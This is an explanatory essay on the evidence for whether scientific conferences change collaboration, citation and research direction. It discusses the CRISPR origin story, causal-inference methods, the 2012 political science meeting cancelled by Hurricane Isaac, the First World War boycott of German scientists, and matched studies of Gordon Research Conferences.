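# Whether scientific conferences change collaboration and research direction, and what the evidence implies for claims about AI safety gatherings

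## What it means for a conference to have an effect

The effect of a scientific conference is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Conferences range from annual meetings with thousands of speakers to workshops for a few dozen people. Universities and funders pay for researchers to travel to them because they assume that meetings lead to new partnerships, spread ideas and sometimes turn a field towards new problems. Economists and sociologists have begun to test that assumption by estimating the effects of conferences. Their results also bear on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, where people credit particular gatherings with changing the field.

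There is little direct evidence about the effects of conferences, given how much is spent on them. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) attribute this to the lack of a good comparison, because nobody normally knows how the papers at a conference would have fared without it.

### A meeting in Puerto Rico

People usually offer a story instead. Two researchers met, later they worked together or took up a new topic, and someone credits the meeting. A famous example is CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2011 the microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna met at a café during a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and talked about their research on a walk through the old town. They published the tool in 2012 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020. Chemistry World (2020)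 wrote that "one of the greatest collaborations in biochemical history started in a café".

The details make the credit harder to assign. According to the Nobel Prize's *Genetic scissors* (2020), a popular account of the award, Charpentier had published a key finding that March, wanted a biochemist to work with, and travelled to the conference intending to meet Doudna. If the organisers had cancelled it, she could have sent an email. The email might have led nowhere, and the walk might have mattered a great deal, but nobody can check because the events happened only once.

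Even if the walk in San Juan was decisive for Doudna and Charpentier, the field would probably have had some version of the tool within months without it. *The Rapid Rise of CRISPR* (Koppes, 2018) recounts that Virginijus Šikšnys, a Lithuanian biochemist, worked independently of them and announced the technology in the same year. The journal Cell had rejected his paper in April 2012, according to Scientific American, so his work did not depend on their publication. Their paper went online on 28 June and his, which was not identical, on 25 September, according to ScienceInsider's *With prestigious prize, an overshadowed CRISPR researcher wins the spotlight* (2018).

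### Collaboration, diffusion and research direction

A conference can change collaboration, diffusion and research direction, which are easy to confuse. Collaboration is who works with whom, and joint papers or grant applications measure it fairly well. Diffusion is the spread of an idea to new users. Researchers usually measure it by citations, although a citation may reflect anything from deep influence to courtesy. Research direction is the topics a person or field works on, regardless of how much they produce or with whom.

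The San Juan case could include all of these outcomes. The new partnership was a collaboration. If someone in the audience for Charpentier's talk later cited her finding, that was diffusion. Doudna's group had been studying a more complex class of CRISPR systems, and its move to Cas9 was a modest change of research direction. But one outcome often occurs without the others. Two people can start writing together on a subject they both already studied, and a listener can cite a talk in one sentence without changing their own research. Evidence that conferences produce co-authors or citations is therefore not evidence that they change what anyone studies.

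Claims about a conference's effect can also concern either individual researchers or a whole field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on a neglected topic, and a workshop persuades ten others to take it up. The change may be the largest of those ten researchers' careers, but it raises the topic's share of the field's effort only from 5 to 6 per cent, and the share returns to 5 per cent if they drift back after two years. Agenda change means a lasting shift in the share of a field's effort that goes to a topic, and producing that shift takes much more than persuading a few researchers.

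### Why a story of influence is weak evidence

Any claim about a meeting's effect includes a claim about what would have happened if the meeting had not taken place or the person had not attended (the counterfactual). For example, two people who begin a project at a conference in June might otherwise have begun it by email in July.

Selection makes it hard to use non-attendees to estimate what attendees would have done without the meeting, because the two groups already differ. A biologist who flies to a workshop on coral genetics was probably going to write about coral genetics anyway. A meeting can also cause displacement, in which a new collaboration or topic replaces one that would otherwise have existed, so the total does not rise. The biologist may start a project with someone she met at the workshop and drop one she had planned with a colleague in her department.

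A conference can also result from a change in research direction. Organisers often call a meeting because interest in a topic is already growing, as when the first workshop on a new virus follows the first rush of papers about it. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, describe the conferences, trade shows and ceremonies that shape professions and industries as both products and drivers of their fields. Their own article is a small example, as they trace their interest in the subject to informal conversations at management conferences with colleagues who were already collecting data at trade shows and ceremonies.

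### How researchers estimate a conference effect

Simply comparing a field before and after a meeting solves none of these problems. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a guide for officials, ranks designs without a comparison group among the weakest, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

A randomised experiment gives the cleanest comparison. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a meeting with 500 places and the organisers draw lots. Because chance decides who gets an offer, winners and losers should be alike in talent, ambition and prior interests, and in ways nobody has measured. Three years later, 80 of the 500 winners (16 per cent) and 50 of the 500 losers (10 per cent) have started a project with another applicant, a gap of 6 percentage points. If each group had only 50 people, and eight winners and five losers had started projects, chance alone would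 produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central handbook on evaluation, warns that small samples can both hide real effects and suggest false ones.

Some winners will fall ill and miss the conference, and some losers will get in as a speaker's guest. The 6 points therefore measure the effect of being offered a place, whether or not the person used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect, and it is usually smaller than the effect of attending. Sometimes researchers can estimate only this effect. In *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) knew which conference talks people could attend without a timetable clash, but not which ones they attended.

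The effect of attending can be calculated from the effect of the offer. Suppose 80 per cent of the lottery's winners attended and 20 per cent of the losers did. The offer raised attendance by 60 percentage points and the chance of a new project by 6, so attending raised that chance by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points. The lottery is an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing attendance. The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed that such an estimate holds only for people whose behaviour the instrument changed, as the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains. The 10 points may not apply to eminent scientists who would have attended anyway.

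Without a lottery, a new cheap flight to the host city might serve the same purpose. If 30 per cent of researchers along the route attend, against 20 per cent elsewhere, and 12 per cent later collaborate with a participant, against 11 per cent elsewhere, dividing the 1-point difference in collaboration by the 10-point difference in attendance again gives an effect of 10 percentage points. But a cheap flight also lets people visit each other's laboratories all year round, and if those visits lead to collaborations, some of the 10 points are due to them rather than to the conference.

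Researchers can also use a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as a storm determines almost at random who gets to meet. The best-known case is Hurricane Isaac, which forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. Researchers usually study such events with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. For example, a storm might cancel meeting A while meeting B in the same discipline goes ahead. The outcome would be the share of people on each programme who write a paper with another participant within three years.

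| | Earlier years | Year of the storm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting A (cancelled) | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| Meeting B (held) | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

Joint papers were becoming more common at meeting B. Without the storm, meeting A would have reached 22 per cent if it had followed the same trend. On that assumption, the storm lowered A's figure by 4 points, rather than the 2 points that the data from A alone suggest.

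That "if" is the assumption of parallel trends, which is stronger than it looks. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) shows that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another. Meeting B's rate rose by 2 points, which was an increase of a fifth. If A's rate had also risen by a fifth, it would have reached 24 per cent, and the loss would be 6 points. Data from earlier years can show whether the two meetings' rates used to move together, but cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

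For a similar reason, it matters whether a change is given in percentage points or per cent. A rise from 18 to 22 per cent is a rise of 4 percentage points, or about 22 per cent of the starting figure. The two measures differ most for rare events, and a collaboration between any given pair of scientists is very rare. One hundred participants make 4,950 possible pairs. If a meeting raises each pair's chance of collaborating from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, the increase is 50 per cent, or a tenth of a percentage point, or about five more collaborations.

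All these designs measure effects on people better than effects on fields. If a meeting redirected a whole field, researchers who stayed at home would change course along with those who attended, so comparing the two groups would show little. The UK government handbook calls this mixing between groups contamination. Evaluation is also harder, according to the UK government guide for officials, when effects are small, build up gradually or occur alongside many other influences. Changes in research direction tend to have all three features, while a joint grant application can follow a meeting within weeks.

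### How a meeting might act

The most obvious way a conference can affect collaboration is by making it easier to find partners. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, list what a scientist would want to know about a possible partner: complementary skills, current interests, access to money and equipment, available time, and personal chemistry. Little of this appears on a university web page, but a few minutes of conversation can reveal much of it. *Engineering serendipity*, a study of knowledge sharing among scientists, adds that people prefer partners who resemble them, so they may never seek out different ones without some prompting. Trust also matters, because a joint project commits people to working together for years. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) treats trust-building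 as one of the main benefits of face-to-face contact.

Diffusion can work through awareness, because far more papers appear than anyone can follow and a talk may introduce a listener to relevant work she would have missed. A talk may also get her to engage with work she already knew about. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe the researcher who plans to read an interesting paper later and never does. A conference acts as a commitment, because someone who has paid for the trip, scheduled the talk and taken a seat will probably listen to it.

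Feedback, by contrast, changes the work itself. De Leon and McQuillin call this "maturation" and separate it from "advertisement", in which more people hear about a paper. An author may improve a paper after questions from the audience, or because preparing a talk exposed a gap in the argument. If a conference is cancelled late, some of the benefit of preparation remains because the speakers have already prepared their talks.

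The mechanisms most relevant to research direction are shared priorities and contact with funders. Lampel and Meyer argue that in young fields, meetings help people set standards, agree on a vocabulary and come to see themselves as members of a field. Participants may also leave with a common view of which problems to prioritize. A funder who attends can then pay people to work on those problems, but this makes it harder to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of the money. If researchers change topic after a meeting at which a foundation announced grants for that topic, they might have done the same had the foundation only advertised the grants.

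### Kinds of gathering

The annual meetings of academic societies are large and fairly open. The American Political Science Association's meeting lasts four days and has close to 3,000 presenters, and a typical panel has four papers, a chair and one or two discussants. Each attendee sees only a small part of the meeting. *AI-Assisted Curation of Conference Scholarship* (2026), which catalogues two decades of presentations at an American social work society, raises the concern that dense programmes fragment attention and favour people who already know the field. The scale does give researchers who study conferences thousands of papers and participants to compare.

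One-week specialist meetings bring perhaps one or two hundred people to one site, often with shared meals and a single programme for everyone. They offer far more repeated contact, which should favour trust and collaboration. They also attract people already committed to the topic, so selection bias is a greater worry.

Grant-forming workshops are meant to create teams. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) describes the Scialog conferences, where organisers assign participants to discussion groups of different sizes and the participants then form collaborations. Because the organisers decide who talks to whom, researchers can compare people who shared a group with people who did not. However, a grant's rules can require some of the collaboration being measured. Applicants for the Harvard grants that Boudreau and colleagues studied had to name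 at least one co-investigator, so every application was a collaboration, and the useful measure was who applied with whom.

At invitation-only meetings the organisers choose the guests, often for their influence or their known interest in the subject. Some of these meetings have what Lampel and Meyer call a strong field mandate, because the main actors in the field have given them formal authority or because they have no serious rival. Others are places to network, and any influence comes through what small groups of guests do afterwards. Organisers' plans often fail, and meetings that nobody designed to shape a field sometimes do so, so a meeting's stated aim is a poor guide to what it achieved. The effect is also harder to estimate the better the organisers are at inviting the right people, because nobody comparable is left uninvited to compare the guests with.

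## Meetings that were cancelled or closed to some scientists

Researchers can learn what a meeting does by following people who planned to attend one that was cancelled. The best evidence of this kind comes from the 2012 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association, which was cancelled because of Hurricane Isaac. The First World War is a much larger case, because it cut scientists on each side off from most of the other side's conferences and journals for years.

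### The storm and the comparison meeting

The association was due to open its meeting in New Orleans on 30 August 2012. Isaac had become a tropical storm by 21 August, and Louisiana declared a state of emergency on the 26th. On the 29th, with less than 48 hours' notice, the association cancelled the meeting, explaining that it was "not prudent to convene" (announcement reproduced in an early draft of de Leon and McQuillin's paper).

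By then the association had published the programme, which named 4,203 authors, chairs and discussants. The list was settled before the storm formed, so the storm could affect only whether those people met. *Lost in the Storm* (2018), by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, used the list to look for collaborations that the cancellation had prevented. De Leon and McQuillin used the same event to look for citations that it had prevented.

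Both studies used the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting as a control. It is the other very large American conference in the field and has almost the same format. It takes place in April, so the August cancellation could not have changed who attended. Its participants are less established, averaging 1.03 publications in the previous five years, compared with 1.66 at the meetings of the association that cancelled. A stable difference like this does not bias a difference-in-differences estimate.

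To study collaboration, Campos and colleagues used the programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012. These listed 17,467 academics in 36,956 entries, since many appeared more than once. For each entry, the researchers searched about 114,000 working papers and 200,000 published articles for a later paper that the person wrote with someone else on the same programme. They excluded working papers that appeared within a year of the meeting, and articles that appeared within about two and a half years, because the authors had probably begun them before the meeting. They also excluded pairs who had presented a paper together at that meeting.

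Their regression treats each person's outcome, which is 1 if the person later collaborated with another participant and 0 if not, as a sum:

> later collaboration = the person's usual tendency to collaborate + the usual gap between the two meetings + the change common to both meetings that year + the person's changing circumstances + the effect of the cancellation + chance

The "usual tendency" is a separate constant for each person, so a sociable scholar is compared with herself in other years rather than with less sociable scholars. The "changing circumstances" are her publications, her number of past co-authors, how many of them were on the same programme, and the size of her institution. The cancellation term applies only to people on the 2012 New Orleans programme and captures the part of their outcomes that the other terms, including those for the person, the meeting and the year, don't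 explain.

### The missing collaborations

The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 15.6 per cent across all eight meetings. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.7 to 4.1 points. Among 4,203 people, a drop of 2.4 points means about 100 who would otherwise have found a co-author at the meeting. A simpler count, without the regression's controls, gives 76 lost pairs out of 8.8 million possible ones.

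Campos and colleagues describe the same 2.4-point difference as a 16 per cent fall and as an 18 per cent rise. The fall is measured from the 15.6 per cent chance with the meeting, and 2.4 is about 15 or 16 per cent of 15.6. The rise is measured from the 13.2 per cent chance without the meeting, and 2.4 is 18 per cent of 13.2.

The programme does not show which author of a joint paper would have attended, so the full sample includes some people who would not have. The economists therefore repeated the analysis with "sure participants", the 69 per cent who appeared as a sole author, chair or discussant. The table gives their estimates for different kinds of co-author. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if the true effect were zero, chance would produce one so large less than one time in 20.

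| Later wrote with a participant who was… | Average share | Change, all participants | Change, sure participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone on the programme | 15.6% | −2.4 points* | −2.4 points* |
| at a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2* | −2.7* |
| at the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5* | −1.2 |
| in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| in the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
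| a new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9* | −1.6 |

The main result and the result for different institutions hold in both samples. They also make sense, since colleagues at the same institution can meet without a conference.

The result for themes is less certain. The association sorts its panels into 52 main themes, such as political psychology or legislative studies. In the full sample, the cancellation roughly halved the chance of a later collaboration within a theme, and Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly bring together people who already work on closely related topics. But among sure participants, the estimate for the same theme is half as large and no longer statistically significant, and the estimate for different themes is larger. If Campos and colleagues are right, the lost collaborations need not have involved any change of research direction. Neither Isaac study measured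 what participants later researched.

Campos and colleagues also found no effect on people in the same session, who had the most obvious occasion to talk. This differs from the Harvard experiment, in which sharing a room made a joint application more likely. But collaborations within a session are so rare that the estimate is imprecise. The data are equally compatible with no fall and with a fall of about 1 point from a base of 1.8, which would be more than half of all such collaborations.

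### Displacement

Political scientists who missed the meeting kept working and could have found other collaborators. To check, Campos and colleagues counted each participant's published papers over two years.

For every 1,000 people on the cancelled programme, the estimates imply 24 fewer joint papers with other participants and 18 more with people who were not on the programme, a net loss of about five. The evidence that outside collaborations replaced the lost ones is only suggestive, because it rests on the signs of these estimates, none of which is statistically significant. Participants also found fewer new co-authors from the programme, by about one for every 40 people, but their total number of new co-authors did not fall. The loss from the programme is clearer, at about one for every 18 people, when the economists exclude people who attended both meetings in the same year and so had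 another chance to meet.

The total number of published papers did not detectably change either. The estimate is a loss of 10 papers per 1,000 people, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 50 to a gain of about 30. At their earlier rate, 1,000 participants would publish around 530 papers in two years, so the study rules out a collapse in output but not a fall of several per cent.

The significance of the 16 per cent figure depends a good deal on displacement. A university that pays for a researcher's trip may care only that she finds a good partner, but a funder that wants more collaboration across the discipline gets much less if most of the new partnerships replace others.

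### Better partners, or better papers?

A meeting could still be worth holding if the partnerships it creates are better than those it replaces. Among the 3,828 pairs who later published together, those from the cancelled meeting published in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. They were also 9 percentage points less likely to publish in a journal in the top quarter by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited.

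This comparison covers only pairs who published, and the storm changed which pairs those were. If the meeting would have created 50 strong partnerships, cancelling it would lower the average among published pairs even if none of the remaining pairs did worse as a result. Estimates for all possible pairs are consistent with this, because almost the whole loss of joint publications was in top-quarter journals. The five-place difference is therefore better explained by the loss of strong collaborations than by harm to the ones that survived.

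Campos and colleagues also think conferences help people find better partners, rather than helping existing partners improve their work in person. If face-to-face work mattered most, the storm should have harmed conference papers with two authors due to attend more than those with one. They found no such difference, but only 59 of the published papers had two authors who were sure participants, so the test could have missed a large effect.

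The economists also looked at cliques, using a clustering coefficient that measures how often a person's co-authors have also written with each other. It falls as people find partners outside their circle. For people on the cancelled programme it fell less than the economists' model predicted, and the difference was statistically significant once they excluded those who attended both meetings. A cautious reader might give this result little weight, because the drop in clustering among Midwest participants nearly doubled between the 2010 and 2011 meetings, from 0.022 to 0.043, with no cancellation. The drop for the cancelled New Orleans meeting differed from that of the year before by only 0.009.

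Evidence from economics also suggests that presenting a paper at a conference may do little to get it into a better journal. Minondo (2020), in *Comments are welcome*, used the acknowledgements in 685 published papers by recent PhD candidates to count each paper's comments, seminars and conference presentations. Papers with more conference presentations appeared in better journals, but the link disappeared once he adjusted for individual comments and seminars. Some of those comments may have come from people met at conferences, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect he wanted to measure. His result also concerns the papers that were presented, whereas Campos and colleagues' journal ranks concern work that began later.

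### The missing citations

To study diffusion, de Leon and McQuillin assembled 29,142 papers from the same eight programmes. Their citation analysis used all 12,070 papers from the American Political Science Association and a random fifth of the Midwest papers. They looked up each paper on Google Scholar two and four years after the 2012 meetings. Their regression resembles the one for collaboration, but its unit of analysis is the paper rather than the person. It controls for the authors' record and institution and allows the two series of meetings to follow different trends.

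After four years, the cancellation had lowered a paper's chance of having at least one citation by 5.7 percentage points (given as five in the published abstract). By then, 14.5 per cent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited. The estimate implies that about 20 per cent would have been cited had the meeting gone ahead, a rise of 39 per cent. The 16 per cent figure for collaboration is a fall, and the equivalent rise is 18 per cent.

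The citation result is also less precise, with a confidence interval running from almost nothing to about 11 points. Comparing papers by the same author gives a larger effect of 9 points. But when de Leon and McQuillin restricted the sample to papers from the two meetings with closely similar authors, the four-year effect was 4.7 points and no longer statistically significant. They also did not detect an effect on the chance of reaching five or ten citations after four years. The evidence therefore supports a modest kind of diffusion, in which papers go from no citations to one or two.

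Some of the effect seems to arise because fewer papers from the cancelled meeting could be found at all. Two years later, they were about 6 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar, where only 27 per cent of all the papers could be found. The association encourages its speakers to post their papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online archive, and the cancellation might have weakened that encouragement. This cannot fully explain the gap, which was still more than 4 points when the economists excluded papers available only there.

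De Leon and McQuillin then compared citations from conference participants with citations from outsiders. If a conference works mainly by advertising a paper, cancelling the conference should reduce citations from participants more. Both kinds fell by a similar proportion, about 45 per cent of their average. This favours maturation, in which authors improve or finish a paper because of the meeting. Citations from people in the same session fell further, by roughly their entire average. That estimate is not significant at the 5 per cent level, but the estimate for authors with more than two previous publications is. A well-known scholar's paper may need little improvement but still gain from an audience of specialists.

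### Whether newcomers gain most

The 2014 draft made a stronger claim about who benefits, reporting significant effects only for authors outside the top 100 institutions and for those who had never posted a paper in the archive. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences’ impact* reported the conclusion that conferences reduce inequality between institutions.

That draft found that presenting a paper led to 17 to 26 extra downloads within 15 months. Few Midwest authors used the archive, so the draft compared papers from the cancelled association with only 107 Midwest papers. In de Leon and McQuillin's 2016 draft, the advantage for newcomers applied to downloads, while the citation effects were "more general". The final version has a larger Midwest sample and estimates a gain of about five downloads per paper. This is an average over all papers, including the many that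 nobody uploaded, so it is not directly comparable with the first estimate.

The published paper still says that gains are "most noticeable for less prominent authors", but the estimates differ more in statistical significance than in size. The cancellation lowered the chance of a citation by 6.5 percentage points for authors with no previous publications, 6.1 points for those with one or two, and 5.4 points for those with more. Only the first estimate is close to statistically significant, largely because authors with no previous publications wrote about half the papers, which made their estimate the most precise. The figures do not show that newcomers gain more than established scholars, although a similar loss in points may be proportionally larger for newcomers, who are less likely to be cited to begin with.

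The evidence for a difference between institutions is stronger. Papers from outside the top 100 lost 8.9 points, while papers from the top ten gained 12.4. The gain is based on 1,841 papers and is not significant by itself, but the gap between the two groups is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. De Leon and McQuillin suggest that a conference may shift citations from authors at leading institutions to others.

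### Other explanations

The meeting in New Orleans was also a job market, and the storm cancelled universities' interviews for posts beginning the following year. If some candidates then left research or took unsuitable posts, they would have written fewer papers with other participants for reasons unrelated to the missed panels.

Campos and colleagues found little sign that the cancellation affected careers. The same share of candidates in the field secured academic posts as in the years before and after, with slightly fewer faculty posts and slightly more postdoctoral ones. Participants with no earlier publications were not clearly less likely to publish later. A large effect through careers therefore looks unlikely. But job interviews also introduce people to one another, so a meeting without a job market might create fewer collaborations than this one.

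Before the storm, 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott the venue because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages. About half of them appear in the data, and only 30 registered for New Orleans. The regression compares each person with herself, so the petitioners' absence does not by itself distort it. But those who did register may have found fewer of their likely partners on the programme, and so would have collaborated less with other participants even if the meeting had gone ahead. The control for past co-authors on the programme deals with part of that problem. The programme was also only about 4 per cent shorter than in 2011, petitioners did not switch to the Midwest meeting, and the participants' publication records and earlier collaborations showed no clear shift. So the boycott probably did not produce the result, although it could have made a small contribution.

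A harder problem is that there was only one storm. The confidence intervals reflect chance differences between thousands of people or papers, but not between one year's meeting and the next, which every participant shares. If the 2012 programme happened to bring together people with less to offer each other, that would appear in the regression as an effect of the storm, and a larger sample of participants would not help. More cancelled meetings would help, but during the pandemic organisers moved many meetings online, which is different from losing them altogether.

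Other features of the case make the estimates too low, if anything. The speakers had already prepared their talks and could go to the next year's meeting. The association posted a printed programme to everyone, so they could still discover each other's work, and people who attended both series had met in April. The Isaac studies therefore estimate the effect of missing one large meeting in a field with many others, and provide little evidence about a field that has no others.

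De Leon and McQuillin think it is reasonable to extend their results to other conferences, especially in the social sciences, but they expect the mechanisms to vary. Almost half the papers at the association's meetings came from authors without a previous publication, and panels had discussants whose job was to criticise the papers. Both features make papers more likely to mature through feedback. A small workshop of established specialists without discussants would probably improve papers less and advertise them more.

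### Science divided by war

The First World War closed meetings to scientists on a much larger scale than a storm could. In the years before the war, German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, led by Britain, France and later the United States, lost most of their contact with those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers that formally lasted until 1926.

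*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still barred them from about half in 1925. Germany sent 174 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1908 and 70 in 1912. It sent 106 delegates in 1928, after sending none in 1920 or 1924 because the organisers did not invite Germans.

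To measure how knowledge spread, Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals and compared citations of recent research from the author's own country, from other countries on the same side of the war, and from the opposing side. Relative to citations of research from home, the share going to the opposing side fell by 0.22, or about 85 per cent. Citations of the other side's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so ignorance of the new work explains the drop better than a refusal to cite enemy research.

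The economists also compared the wording of paper titles. Similarity between the two sides' papers fell by half a standard deviation relative to similarity between papers from the same country. This is more direct evidence about research direction than anything in the Isaac studies, because it suggests the two sides' subjects became less alike. However, titles are a crude guide to subject, and scientists in a country at war may change topic for other reasons.

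Scientists' output also suffered if they had depended on leading research from the opposing side. Iaria and colleagues compared these scientists with others in the same country who had depended on research from home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who were in the first group, fell by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who were in the second. The general pattern held when the economists allowed for yearly changes specific to each field on each side, and when they left out chemists, whom governments had recruited to develop weapons. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also did not die in disproportionate numbers.

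None of this can be credited to conferences alone, because journals stopped arriving on time during the same period. Iaria and colleagues measured the delays using the stamps Harvard's librarians put on each issue. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took around 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Deliveries were nearly back to normal by 1927, just after the boycott ended. Scientists lost and regained access to journals and meetings at about the same time, so there is no period in which they had the other side's journals but not its meetings. Letters and personal visits presumably became rarer too.

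International congresses almost disappeared for everyone during the war, but citations between countries on the same side fell much less than citations across the divide, and the similarity of papers from same-side countries did not fall significantly. Journals may explain much of this, since the British journal Nature still reached Harvard within about 27 days, compared with 10 before the war. Personal contact may also explain much of it, since allies could still write to one another, visit, and hold their own conferences. In 2012, by contrast, the political scientists kept their journals, working papers and email, and lost only a four-day meeting in New Orleans.

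## Attendance lists, venue locations and the cost of travel

Storms rarely cancel conferences, so most studies use meetings that went ahead. Researchers start with the attendance list and look for people who might have attended but did not. They can match each attendee to one of these people with a similar record. They can also use an instrumental variable that makes attendance easier or harder, such as the distance to the venue, a direct flight or a visa rule.

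Travel costs, registration fees and visa requirements can be considerable obstacles to attending conferences. According to *The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* (2026), registration for a leading conference in that field and a two-day side event costs US$1,280, and the flight from New Zealand often costs over NZ$3,000 to the United States and NZ$5,000 to Europe. Nature's *Citizenship privilege harms science* (2024) reports that citizens of 132 of 134 countries in the global south need a visa to visit the United States, compared with 20 of 61 in the global north. In April 2024, the next available visa appointment at the US consulate in Bogotá was in March 2026.

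### Fifteen conferences in biology

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of one-week specialist meetings in the natural sciences. Each meeting brings 80 to 150 people to a remote site, with informal activities in the afternoons. Applicants submit an abstract, and the organisers decide whom to accept. Chai and Freeman digitised the attendance lists of 15 biology meetings from 1992 to 1995, on subjects such as wound repair and cell death. The lists contained 1,254 people.

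The best comparison group would have been people who were accepted but did not attend. Chai and Freeman planned to use this group but could not get the data because of the organisers' privacy concerns. Instead, they searched Medline, a database covering about nine million biomedical researchers, for non-attendees whose recent papers shared an attendee's three main subject keywords. For each attendee, they then chose the one or two closest matches in experience, publications, collaborations and citations. The 2,016 non-attendees they chose had similar averages and trends to the attendees over the previous five years.

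Matching cannot remove all selection bias. Two biologists with identical records may differ in whether they are looking for a collaborator, and the one who is looking is more likely to apply. Chai and Freeman therefore also predicted attendance from distance to the venue, years since first publication, and similarity to the average attendee. They used these predictions to estimate how attending affected papers published over the next five years. As before, an asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

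| Outcome | Group | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers with anyone | Everyone | +2.1% |
| Joint papers with attendees | Everyone | −1.8% |
| Joint papers with attendees | People who had already written with an attendee | +19.5%* |
| Joint papers with attendees | People who had not | +9.4%* |
| Citations by attendees | People whom no attendee had cited before | +28.4%* |

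The increase among people without earlier ties is evidence that a meeting creates partnerships, and the citation result is evidence that it spreads ideas. Collaboration between colleagues at the same institution does not explain the new papers, because co-authors who had both attended tended to work further apart than attendees and matched non-attendees who wrote together.

Total collaboration did not clearly increase. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. As with the hurricane, the evidence that a meeting affects whom people work with is stronger than the evidence that it makes them collaborate more, so new collaborations may be replacing others.

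### How much of the difference is selection?

Without the instruments, attending appears to increase joint papers with other attendees by 10.5 times for people with no earlier ties. Chai and Freeman attribute the gap between this figure and 9.4 per cent to selection, since people without ties may attend partly to find collaborators. If they are right, comparing attendees with similar non-attendees exaggerates the effect for this group more than a hundredfold.

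But the two figures are on different scales. The 10.5 is a change in the number of joint papers, while the 9.4 per cent is a rise in *one plus* that number. Chai and Freeman added one to each person's count because their model uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm.

Suppose that in one year 1,000 non-attendees write 10 papers with attendees, 1,000 attendees write 115 with one another, and nobody writes more than one. The attendees' total is higher by 10.5 times the non-attendees' total, but the logarithmic model would put the difference at only about 8 per cent, because it adds one to each person's count and most people in both groups then have a count of 1. The change of scale could therefore produce nearly the whole gap between the two estimates without any selection. The 9.4 per cent effect is also larger than it sounds, since it is equivalent to roughly one extra joint paper a year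 for every ten attendees without earlier ties.

The results for all attendees together are better evidence of selection. Without the instruments, the estimate is that attending increased joint papers with other attendees by 41 per cent. With the instruments, the estimate is a 1.8 per cent decrease, with a confidence interval from a 9 per cent decrease to a 6 per cent increase. Adding one to each count could not have turned an increase into a decrease, although it can shrink a percentage. Selection could therefore explain the whole apparent effect.

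That result is hard to reconcile with the gains of 19.5 and 9.4 per cent, because those two groups make up the whole sample and a gain in both should mean a gain overall. The conflict may arise partly because the calculations differ. People without earlier ties had, by definition, no joint papers before the meeting, so Chai and Freeman had to compare attendees with non-attendees afterwards instead of comparing changes over time. The 9.4 per cent estimate therefore depends especially heavily on the instruments.

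### Whether the instruments are valid

All three instruments could affect collaboration other than through attendance. Thirteen of the 15 meetings took place in New Hampshire or Rhode Island. A biologist in Boston lives near those venues, but also near many other biologists, whom she can meet all year. Chai and Freeman acknowledge that geography may matter in other ways and that organisers do not choose venues at random.

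Experience and similarity are more doubtful. A senior scientist has had longer to make contacts and may run a larger laboratory. Someone whose record resembles the average attendee's probably works on the same problems, and so is more likely to write a paper with an attendee even if she never goes to the meeting.

Differences among attendees add to the doubt. Those in the first ten years of their publishing careers formed 64 per cent more collaborations with other attendees than their seniors did. People who lived nearer the venue and people with more typical records also formed more. Everyone in this comparison attended, so attendance cannot explain the differences. Either the instruments affect collaboration directly, or attending helps some people more than others. Chai and Freeman favour the second explanation, but their data cannot separate the two. Senior researchers were more likely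 to attend but formed fewer collaborations when they did, so some errors may raise the estimate and others lower it, and it is unclear whether 9.4 per cent is too high or too low. Chai and Freeman say that part of the pattern reflects the conference's role as a route to collaboration "rather than a purely causal impact".

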